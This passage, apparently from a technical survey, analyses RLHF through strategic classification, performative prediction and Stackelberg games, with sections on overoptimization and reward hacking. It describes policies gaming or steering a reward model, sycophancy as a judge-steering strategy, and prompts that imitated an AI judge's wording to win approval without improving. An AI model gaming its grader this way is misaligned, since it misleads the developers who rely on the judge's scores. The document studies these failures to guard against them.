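Outside those conditions the difference can be large. In the earlier threshold example, answers of quality 0.5 or more are good, and gaming can raise an answer's apparent quality by up to 0.2. Suppose the developer starts with a threshold of 0.5, can move it in steps of 0.01, and changes it only if the new one would make fewer errors on the latest answers. Under the 0.5 threshold, bad answers pile up at an apparent quality of exactly 0.5, and a threshold of 0.51 would reject them all, along with a few good ones. So the developer raises the threshold to 0.51, and bad answers then pile up at 0.51.

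This continues until the threshold reaches 0.6. The pile now holds every answer with a true quality between 0.4 and 0.6, half of them good and half bad. Rejecting the pile would cause at least as many errors as accepting it, so retraining stops. The judge is stable but misclassifies 10% of all answers. A threshold of 0.7 is also stable and would misclassify none, but retraining from 0.5 never reaches it. The theorem does not apply because the loss is a count of errors, which jumps as the threshold moves and so is neither smooth nor strongly convex.

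### A simulation with credit applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They used the records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, from a public credit data set. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they held. The lender used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of default from a weighted sum of the features.

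Applicants wanted a low score and paid a cost equal to the squared size of their change divided by 2ε. The best response to these payoffs is

x′ = x − εφ

for the features they can change. If ε is 1 and a feature has a weight of 0.3, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.3 standard deviations. A larger ε means cheaper gaming, and it is also the sensitivity of the distribution map, since changing the weights by one unit moves the data by ε. Gaming did not affect who defaulted. In every round the applicants started again from their original records. The simulator is now part of WhyNot, a public software package.

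The experiment used values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000 for ε. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Only ε = 0.01 satisfied the theorem's condition, which with these data requires ε to be below about 0.02. In a smaller version with two features, both open to gaming, retraining settled close to the optimal model at ε = 25 but kept oscillating at ε = 100. So retraining can work far beyond the range in which the theorem guarantees it. The model also remained useful under fairly heavy gaming, with accuracy near 70% at ε = 80, compared with the 55% that a lender would get by predicting that nobody defaults.

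The credit simulation is an easy test, however, because its response rule shifts every applicant by the same amount. The differences between good and bad risks remain after gaming, and the lender can recover them by refitting. In the threshold example, gaming makes good and bad answers look identical, so refitting cannot separate them. A policy that learns to make poor answers look like good ones would be closer to the threshold example than to the credit simulation.

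### What a stable judge would mean in training

Wolf and colleagues restate the definitions for a reward model with parameters φ. Deploying the reward model means training a policy against it, and D(φ) is the distribution of prompts together with the resulting policy's answers. A reward model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every reward model is evaluated on its own policy's answers. It is performatively stable if training a policy against it and refitting it to that policy's answers produces the same reward model.

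A developer with a stable judge could stop collecting new labels and refitting. The judge's measured accuracy would also still apply after another round of training, because that round would produce the same kind of answers. Checking for stability would take one training run and one batch of labels. Because labels are noisy, the refitted judge would never match the previous one exactly, and the developer would have to decide whether the difference was larger than chance would explain.

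The assumption that the environment has no memory fits a developer who restarts the policy from the same point in every round. If the developer continues from the previous policy, the answers depend on earlier judges as well as the current one, so D(φ) is no longer a single distribution.

Wolf and colleagues add that a stable reward model would not be overoptimized, because it would still perform optimally on the answers it brings about. This seems too strong, because "optimally" here means as well as any available judge could do on those answers, which may not be very well. The judge with a threshold of 0.6 meets the definition but accepts bad answers that have been altered to pass. If a policy's answers mislead the human labellers, a judge can also be stable and reproduce their mistakes.

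A performatively optimal judge would not necessarily produce the best policy either, because performative risk measures the judge's errors, not the quality of the answers. A judge could lower its risk by steering the policy towards answers that are easy to grade, just as the optimal forecaster made the coin easier to predict. A developer who wanted good answers as well as accurate grades would have to include both in the loss.

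Retraining might not lead to a stable judge. Wolf and colleagues warn that a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy, so D is generally not ε-sensitive and the convergence theorem gives no guarantee for repeated RLHF.

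## Third view: the trained model leads and the judge follows

In the game of Hardt and colleagues, the classifier's designer commits first and everyone else responds. A developer who refits the judge to each new policy's answers reverses this order, so the third view treats the policy as the leader of the Stackelberg game and the judge as the follower.

### Update speed and the order of moves

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. In its model, agents revise their features at a fixed pace, and the decision-maker chooses whether to update faster or slower than they do.

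Suppose spammers change their emails once a week. If the provider leaves its filter in place for months, the spammers do best by finding emails that get past it. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours, getting past the current filter helps the spammers little, because a new one will soon replace it. They then do best with emails that will get past a filter retrained on those same emails. Drivers for ride-sharing platforms have influenced an algorithm in a similar way. They sometimes logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

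The faster side has time to reach its best response between any two moves of the slower side, so the slower side is in effect the leader. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow decision-maker can reach the equilibrium in which it leads, and that a fast one brings about the equilibrium in which the agents lead. The second result assumes that the gap in speed is large and that the agents' average results approach those of the best fixed choice, taking into account the decision-maker's response to that choice.

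In strategic classification, both sides can do better when the agents lead. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, following never hurts, because the follower sees the leader's move before choosing. Strategic classification is usually not such a game, so Zrnic and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for each order of play in standard prediction problems, including linear regression.

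Suppose a lender predicts repayment from one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and each extra unit of the feature originally goes with one extra unit of repayment. Applicants can all raise the feature by up to 2 without repaying any more. The lender's prediction is a weight times the feature, with no constant term that could cancel the shift. If they all raise the feature by s, the best weight is 1/(1 + s²), so the lender relies less on the feature as the shift grows.

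| Who leads | Applicants' shift | Lender's weight | Lender's added loss | Applicants' gain in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Applicants who lead stop at 1 because they would lose more from the lower weight than they would gain by going further. This leaves both sides better off. If applicants could shift by no more than 1, the order of moves would make no difference. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead in logistic regression where only agents with a bad label can change their features.

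The improvement depends on applicants looking ahead. If they respond only to the current weight, they shift by 2 whenever it is positive, the lender refits to 0.2, and both sides again get the outcome in the first row of the table. So quick refitting alone does not produce the better outcome.

If the model that changes more slowly counts as the leader, the judge leads in ordinary RLHF, where it stays fixed while the policy takes many training steps. The policy leads if the developer refits the judge almost completely between small policy updates. In the rounds that Wolf and colleagues describe, each model adapts fully before the other changes, so speed alone does not determine which one leads. That depends on whether either model's training accounts for the other's response.

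### What a far-sighted policy would maximize

The 2024 method STA-RLHF treated the language model as leader and the reward model as follower, according to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026). In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) use the same order and work out what the leader's training should maximize.

Let J(π, φ) be the average score that judge φ gives policy π, minus the KL penalty. Let φ*(π) be the judge that best fits human verdicts on π's answers. The leader's problem is to

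choose π to maximize J(π, φ*(π)).

This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem, because fitting the judge is one optimization problem inside another. Changing the policy affects J in two ways, so its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) has two parts:

- The standard policy gradient is the effect of changing π while φ stays fixed.
- The parameter-steering gradient is the effect of changing π on the refitted judge, multiplied by the effect of that change in the judge on J.

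Standard training algorithms are myopic. They compute only the standard policy gradient, which treats the current judge as fixed even when the developer is about to refit it.

The parameter-steering gradient depends on how much each answer moves the judge. Statisticians measure this with an influence function, the rate at which fitted parameters change when one example gets slightly more weight in the data. For a prompt x and answer y it is

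I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y; φ*),

where ∇ℓ is the slope of the judge's loss on that answer as φ changes, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the judge's total loss. A large error gives a steep slope and so a large influence. H measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the judge in place.

Gauthier and colleagues show that a far-sighted policy, meaning one trained on both parts of the gradient, in effect maximizes an effective reward:

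effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here r is the judge's score, and g is the slope of that score with respect to φ, averaged over all the policy's answers. The added term is the change in the policy's average score from refitting the judge with slightly more weight on this answer.

For example, suppose a judge scores answers as φ times their formality. The policy currently gives only ordinary answers, which have formality 1 and true quality 1, so the fitted φ is 1. A stilted answer with formality 2 and true quality 0 would score 2, so a myopic policy would switch to it. The judge overrates this answer by 2. Under squared-error loss, its influence on φ is −4, so giving it 1% extra weight would lower φ by about 0.04 and reduce the score of every ordinary answer. Its effective reward is 2 − 4 = −2, compared with 1 for an ordinary answer, so a far-sighted policy would avoid it.

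Gauthier and colleagues call an optimal policy self-correcting, meaning that it discounts answers the judge currently overrates and favours answers the judge underrates.

### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". The myopic policy moves towards answers that the judge overrates, the developer refits the judge to those answers, and over many rounds the policy ends up far from what people want.

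Refitting the judge doesn't solve the problem even though the new labels are correct, partly because the policy keeps changing. By the time the judge has corrected one error, training has led the policy to exploit another in a region where the judge has little data. A judge that is too simple to represent true quality also can't correct one error without creating others.

A proof for a simplified case shows that the process can settle in the wrong place. The policy gives a single answer, which is a list of numbers, and the judge scores it with a weighted sum. The policy also incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the answer's size, so its best answer always points in the direction of the judge's weights. The developer then corrects the judge using the true quality of that one answer, which can scale the weights up or down but can't change their direction. If the weights point slightly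 the wrong way at the start, they always will, because the policy never gives an answer that would reveal the mistake. The policy also overshoots the best answer available in that direction.

This proof covers only a linear judge that sees one answer at a time. For other judges, the theory identifies the term that standard training leaves out, but doesn't prove that leaving it out leads to collapse.

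### Three forms of the correction

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an estimate of the steering term to the judge's score during policy training. The developer sets the estimate's weight.

The exact form uses g · I(x, y) as defined above. It requires inverting H, which is impractical for large models because H has a row and a column for every parameter of the judge. It also requires the true verdict on each answer, because the slope of the loss depends on that verdict.

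The relaxed form drops H, uses the current judge instead of a fully refitted one, and replaces the average slope g with the slope of the answer's own score. It estimates how training the judge on an answer would change the score of that same answer. With squared-error loss it equals

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where U is true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to the judge's parameters. It lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones. For a judge trained on comparisons, the error r − U becomes the judge's overconfidence, which is its predicted probability that one answer beats another minus the true probability. The relaxed form is cheap to compute but still needs true verdicts, which in experiments come from an "oracle", a stand-in for human judgement.

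The lookahead form estimates overconfidence from how the judge's last update changed its preference between two answers, so the policy can choose answers without the oracle. If the update narrowed the gap between the two scores, the judge had probably been too confident. In the experiment with a language model, this estimate had the same sign as the oracle's for about 93% of candidate answers.

### Experiments

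Gauthier and colleagues first ran a simulation in which each answer was a point in ten dimensions and true quality peaked at one point. The judge was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps, and the developer then updated the judge on the 50 most recent answers. The standard policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the policy with the relaxed correction ended up close to the peak. The result held across five random seeds.

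Two simpler changes also helped. Widening the judge from 32 to 256 units per layer made it flexible enough that collapse largely disappeared under standard training. Keeping all past answers, instead of the latest 50, let even the small judge guide the policy close to the peak, though keeping 500 did not reliably do so. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that pooling preference data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. None of these runs included the steering term, so leaving it out isn't enough to cause collapse unless the judge is also too simple or has forgotten too much.

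The second experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, against a judge built on DeBERTa, an older model for analysing text. Only the judge's final layer was trainable. In each of 500 iterations, Llama wrote eight candidate answers to one prompt. Standard training chose the answer with the highest score, while the other two versions added a correction to each score before choosing. Each version then trained Llama to make the chosen answer more likely and updated the judge using the oracle's comparison of that answer with a reference answer.

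The trained models answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without being told which model had written each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed form against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead form against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The relaxed form's lead in the comparisons is too large to attribute to chance, but it uses the oracle to rate every candidate. A developer with such an oracle could choose the answers it rates highest, so a fairer test of foresight would compare the relaxed form with that approach. The oracle was also unusual, because it was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B that rated each answer by the probability it assigned to that answer. The relaxed form may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close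 to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does.

A developer could use only the lookahead form, and its lead is modest. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Each version was trained only once.

Some wins may reflect caution more than knowledge. The instructions to Qwen3.5-9B penalized confident false statements, and the relaxed model sometimes avoided them by declining to answer. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state that begins "United", it said it had no information, while the standard model correctly answered "United Arab Emirates". All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

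The experiment also departs from the theory's order of moves. Both models updated once every four prompts, so neither was clearly faster in Zrnic and colleagues' sense.

The theory also assumes that the judge's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best-fitting judge for each policy. This assumption was false at all 81 points checked during training in the ten-dimensional simulation. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction with and without H at most of these points, so the approximation may work even where the assumption fails.

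### Could a far-sighted policy steer the judge?

A policy that takes into account its effect on the judge could use that effect to raise its scores. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an answer earns a bonus under the effective reward if it pushes the judge towards overrating it. They also describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the judge. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an optimal policy corrects itself.

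In the formality example, the exact formula can reward sabotage. Suppose the policy replaces a tenth of its ordinary answers with slangy ones that have formality −1 and quality −5. The judge would have scored these slangy answers −1, well above their quality, so refitting raises φ from 1 to 1.4. The ordinary answers now score 1.4 and the slangy ones −1.4. The average score rises from 1 to 1.12, while average quality falls from 1 to 0.4. Before the change, the effective reward of a slangy answer was −1 + 4 = 3, three times that of an ordinary answer. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a far-sighted policy would start writing a few terrible answers to raise the scores of the rest.

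The relaxed form would subtract 4 here instead of adding it, because it includes only an answer's effect on its own score and so can't reward an answer for raising the scores of others. The correction that worked in the experiments is therefore safer than the exact one, and its success is not evidence that a fully far-sighted policy would behave well.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this danger in a more general setting, where an agent learns its reward function while trying to maximize it. In the paper's example, a child chooses which parent to ask about a career and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. A child who knows this, and knows that the rewards of banking are easier to get, asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process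 riggable, because the agent's choices change the reward function it can expect to learn. They prove that an agent in a riggable process may accept a result that is worse by every reward function under consideration in order to influence which one it learns.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the agent can't change. For instance, if both parents are sure to give the same answer, a child can't change the answer by choosing which one to ask.

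By analogy, human verdicts on each answer may be fixed, but the policy determines which answers receive verdicts. If a judge could represent true quality exactly and were fitted to data on every kind of answer, the policy's behavior would not affect it. In the formality example, a judge that could score slangy answers separately would give them −5 and keep the other scores the same. A more flexible judge and a fuller record of past answers should therefore limit steering as well as collapse, although Gauthier and colleagues tested them only against collapse.

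Auction designers face a similar problem when bidders bid low now to get lower prices later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) explains that designers often respond by updating prices in batches or after a delay. The delay makes manipulation less worthwhile for bidders who value later gains less than immediate ones.

### Making the judge the leader

Other researchers model the judge as the leader. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents RLHF as a Stackelberg game in which the designer of the reward model moves first, and treats reward hacking as a follower exploiting a badly specified commitment. That order describes a single round well, since the developer chooses the judge and the KL penalty before policy training begins. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a different game, in which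 one policy answers and another improves on the answer.

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) apply the judge-first order to repeated rounds. They object that standard RLHF treats the latest data as given at each refit, although the data depend on the judge that trained the policy. In their two-level problem, the outer level chooses the judge's parameters and the inner level finds the policy's best response. The judge must predict human preferences well on the behaviour of the policy it will produce. In the terms of the second view, they are looking for a performatively optimal judge instead of a stable one.

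The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues trains the policy for several steps, estimates how the trained policy would change if the judge changed slightly, and uses that estimate to adjust the judge. Its gradient therefore includes the policy's response to the judge, while the gradient used by Gauthier and colleagues includes the judge's response to the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. The algorithm thus approaches a judge that small changes no longer improve, though it may not be the best judge overall. The proof assumes that the policy has a single best response to each judge and that the algorithm can compute the required derivatives exactly.

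The experiments used simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences, including some deliberate mistakes. The method needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing ones, and it learned to open the door while a standard method got stuck. The results show that accounting for the policy's response can help when the judge leads, but the experiments didn't include language models.

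A judge chosen this way could still steer the policy towards behaviour that is easy to grade, as any performatively optimal judge could. The general framework of Chakraborty and colleagues lets a developer choose the judge partly by the quality of the resulting policy, but the developer then needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

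## Fourth view: the judge is an imperfect proxy and no game is needed

The first three views differ over who moves first and how each side responds, while the fourth leaves these responses out. Every judge is wrong about some answers, and any method that looks for high scores will tend to find the ones the judge overrates.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest example. A developer draws n answers from a model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither the model nor the judge changes, so there is hardly a game to analyse. Suppose the judge ranks answers correctly except for one in a thousand, which is worthless but scores above everything else. A test on 500 random answers would miss this flaw about 61% of the time. Increasing n improves the answers at first, but it also raises the chance of selecting a worthless one, from 1% at n = 10 to 63% at n = 1,000.

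### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each judge by reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

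They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. Two formulas fit the results, with constants a and b that depend on the judge:

- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The gold reward starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. It returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times that distance under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

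Larger judges had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Policy size made little difference. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, then quality still rises with the score, on average by half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore blame mainly the judge's errors on answers unlike its training data. For instance, a judge may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer.

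### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The curve also appears when training uses no separate judge. Direct alignment methods train a policy directly on preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

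Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The best of m draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ beats the average by roughly σ√(2 ln m). M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, where p is the share of answers that are relevant. A KL divergence of K from the original policy permits about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K draws. Adding comparisons therefore has sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%.

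In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of ln M explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold reward, or about 95–96% with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not reinforcement learning. The bound limits how far quality can rise but does not predict that it will later fall.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a prompted AI judge that checked answers against fixed rubrics. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't cause this, because the two scores would still move together. Ignoring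 a random half of the criteria at each step made the rubric harder to exploit and, late in training, raised the stronger judge's average score by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions.

Measured accuracy can fall sharply even when the reported KL divergence is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its training score rose and the reported divergence stayed below 0.01. A divergence that small, measured over whole answers, would limit the change in accuracy to about eight points, so either the figure is an average per token (a word or part of a word) or chance exaggerated the fall.

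### When a proxy cannot be hacked

"Reward hacking" is the usual name for raising a proxy score at the expense of the true goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards under the two functions. If there is no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

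Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where a policy may assign any probabilities to actions. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither rates all policies equally, they must rank policies in the same order. Under these conditions, an unhackable judge ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy gives each answer. With three possible answers to one prompt, each policy is a point in a triangle, and policies with equal average reward lie on parallel lines. If the judge's lines cross the true reward's lines at an angle, moving the policy in some direction raises the judge's average reward and lowers the true one. Such a direction always exists unless the two sets of lines are parallel and both rewards increase in the same direction.

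With finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, cleaning each of three rooms is worth 1, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot must follow a fixed plan, but not if it can randomize. Suppose the robot switches from always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.2, while the true value falls from 2 to 1.2. Language models choose their outputs at random, so the stricter result for randomized policies is the relevant one. But it shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never make it.

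### Rare, extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

For example, suppose the original policy's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could raise the share scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. That raises the average score by at least 10 but requires a KL divergence of only 0.02. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 10. With heavy tails, the policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence by using rarer and more extreme answers. If quality has light tails, average quality stays close to where it started, because the policy has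 hardly changed.

By contrast, average quality grows without bound as the penalty weight λ shrinks to zero if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. The best policy reweights each answer by exp(score/λ), which splits into one factor for quality and another for error, so selecting for error doesn't interfere with selecting for quality.

It matters a great deal whether the judge's errors are independent of answer quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but adds large, unbiased noise to the scores of middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose scores the noise happened to raise, and strong selection brings average quality back to where it began.

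They tested two open reward models, which appeared to have light tails, and suggest that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on quality. A judge with a bounded score can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, but it can still be overoptimized in the ordinary way, as the bounded rubric scores in *Rubric Dropout* were.

### Proxies that work only near the starting point

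Average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes self-driving cars trained in a traffic simulator to maximize average speed. The cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. The paper defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

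If the correlation is κ, they prove that

gain in quality ≥ (1/κ) × (gain in score − √((1 − κ²)χ²)),

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which for a language model is the average, over the new policy's answers, of how many times as likely each answer has become, minus one. The bound assumes that the new policy never gives an answer the reference policy couldn't give.

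The bound follows from splitting the score into κ times quality plus a remainder uncorrelated with quality. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − κ²), and a change of policy can raise its average by at most that amount times √χ². Any further gain in score must come from quality. With κ = 0.8, a gain in score of 1 and χ² = 1, quality rises by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees that quality rises.

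The χ² divergence is also large for the policy in the heavy-tailed example, at about a million, while its KL divergence is only 0.02. In tests with a language model, a χ² penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for a KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The choice of penalty therefore mattered much less in these tests than having one at all.

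Neither divergence shows where the judge's errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely, equally worthless answers, where the judge overrates only the second. Raising the first answer's share to 70% moves the policy a long way, with a KL divergence of 0.28, but the judge then overrates the policy less. Raising the second answer's share from 33% to 40% has a KL divergence of only 0.013, yet it makes the judge overrate the policy more.

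### AI judges in production

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general account, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". A judge compresses many aspects of quality into one score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. The hypothesis organizes many known failures, but it is not a theorem and doesn't predict when a given judge will fail.

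*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence from working systems. It covers several months of automated prompt improvement for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. One language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions, and the system kept the versions that scored better. An AI judge often assigned the scores. The models' parameters did not change. Wahi lists eleven kinds of failure in four classes: biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong reference labels and reward hacking.

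In one case, the share of explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the instructions began to imitate its preferred wording, although the system had become no better at finding defects. In another case, a wrong label led the optimizer to remove correct rules. Wahi concludes that optimization amplifies a judge's errors instead of averaging them out, and now lets fixed mechanical checks overrule the AI reviewer. Four rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric did not improve its agreement with the reference scores, but making it give reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi's report has one author, its test sets contained at most 100 cases, and a model had produced most of the reference scores for code.

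### What the game models add

The fourth view's overoptimization curve estimates quality throughout optimization, which helps a developer decide when to stop, whereas the best response in a game model describes only the end point. The fourth view also applies to best-of-n, where the model has no incentives.

The main thing this view leaves out is that the judge can be refitted. All of the theorems above treat it as fixed. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new judge for each, adds b·d·ln k to the final gold reward. This estimate assumes that a and b are the same in every round, and therefore that the policy's answers never make the next judge better or worse. The second and third views are about that effect. Wang, Tian and colleagues go beyond a fixed proxy, because their hypothesis includes the judge and policy adapting to each other.

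A game theorist can accept that training finds a judge's errors and reply that this describes only the follower's half of the game, the policy's response to the judge. The developer still has to choose a judge, and errors on ordinary answers are a poor guide to that choice. In the first view's threshold example, the threshold that makes no errors before gaming does worse afterwards than a stricter one. The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues does not help, because the reference policy never produces the disguised answers. To prefer the stricter threshold in advance, the developer needs some model of how the policy will respond.

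The reply is stronger if policies can manipulate judges deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can.

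## Does a trained model respond like a strategic agent?

In the threshold example, 0.7 was the best threshold only because Contestant knew the rule, faced a fixed penalty for each change and always found the best move. A language model in training may meet none of these conditions, and it is a single learner rather than a crowd of applicants.

### The KL penalty as a cost

The KL penalty is the closest thing in training to a manipulation cost. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the judge's score for answer y, π₀(y) the reference model's probability of giving that answer, and π(y) the policy's probability. The policy's objective is

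J(π) = average of r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers.

To prove that the best response given under the first view is correct, write it as a formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. When we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ × (KL divergence of π from π*).

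The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that control theorists had the formula well before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the reference model confidently makes up an answer to a hard question 20% of the time and honestly admits it doesn't know 1% of the time. The judge scores both responses at 1 and everything else at 0, and λ is 0.5. The formula multiplies both probabilities by about 7.4 before rescaling, so the made-up answer rises to 63% and the admission to only 3%. To make them equally common, the judge would have to score the admission 1.5 points higher, because the penalty depends on how likely each response was under the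 reference model, not on whether it is honest.

Unlike the cost of changing phone habits, this price needs no experiment to measure, because the developer sets it.

A more serious difference is that Contestant's cost c(x, x′) applies to a move from one input to another. Training changes how often a policy gives each answer, and the penalty depends on those frequencies, not on how similar two answers are. Jury tries to recover the true label of the original x, but a policy has no original answer that it then disguises as x′, so the relevant human verdict is the one on the answer the policy actually gives.

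The charge also rises as the policy gives an answer more often. Under π*, score minus charge is the same for every answer (0.43 in the example), so the policy gains nothing by shifting probability to any of them. Contestant's charge for a move, by contrast, doesn't depend on how many others make it, so everyone within reach of the threshold moves.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret π* as an updated belief rather than an agent's choice. In Bayesian inference, a prior belief multiplied by the strength of new evidence gives an updated belief. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) is the strength of the evidence, and π* is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would give only the top-scoring answer, even if others were nearly as good. Korbak and colleagues add that some methods match a target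 distribution without reinforcement learning and get comparable results. Both interpretations lead to the same π*, so we can't tell from the formula whether a policy is a strategic agent.

### Does training find the best response?

Training may not reach π* in practice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common training algorithms maximize substitutes that only approximate the objective defining π*. These algorithms also learn from sampled answers, so an answer that the policy never produces receives no reward, however highly the judge would have scored it.

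For example, suppose one answer in a million contains a trick that raises the score from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.05. The policy π* would use the trick 99.8% of the time. But if training samples 100,000 answers, the chance that the trick appears at least once is about 10%. The policy might instead reach it gradually, through answers that contain part of the trick and score slightly better than the rest.

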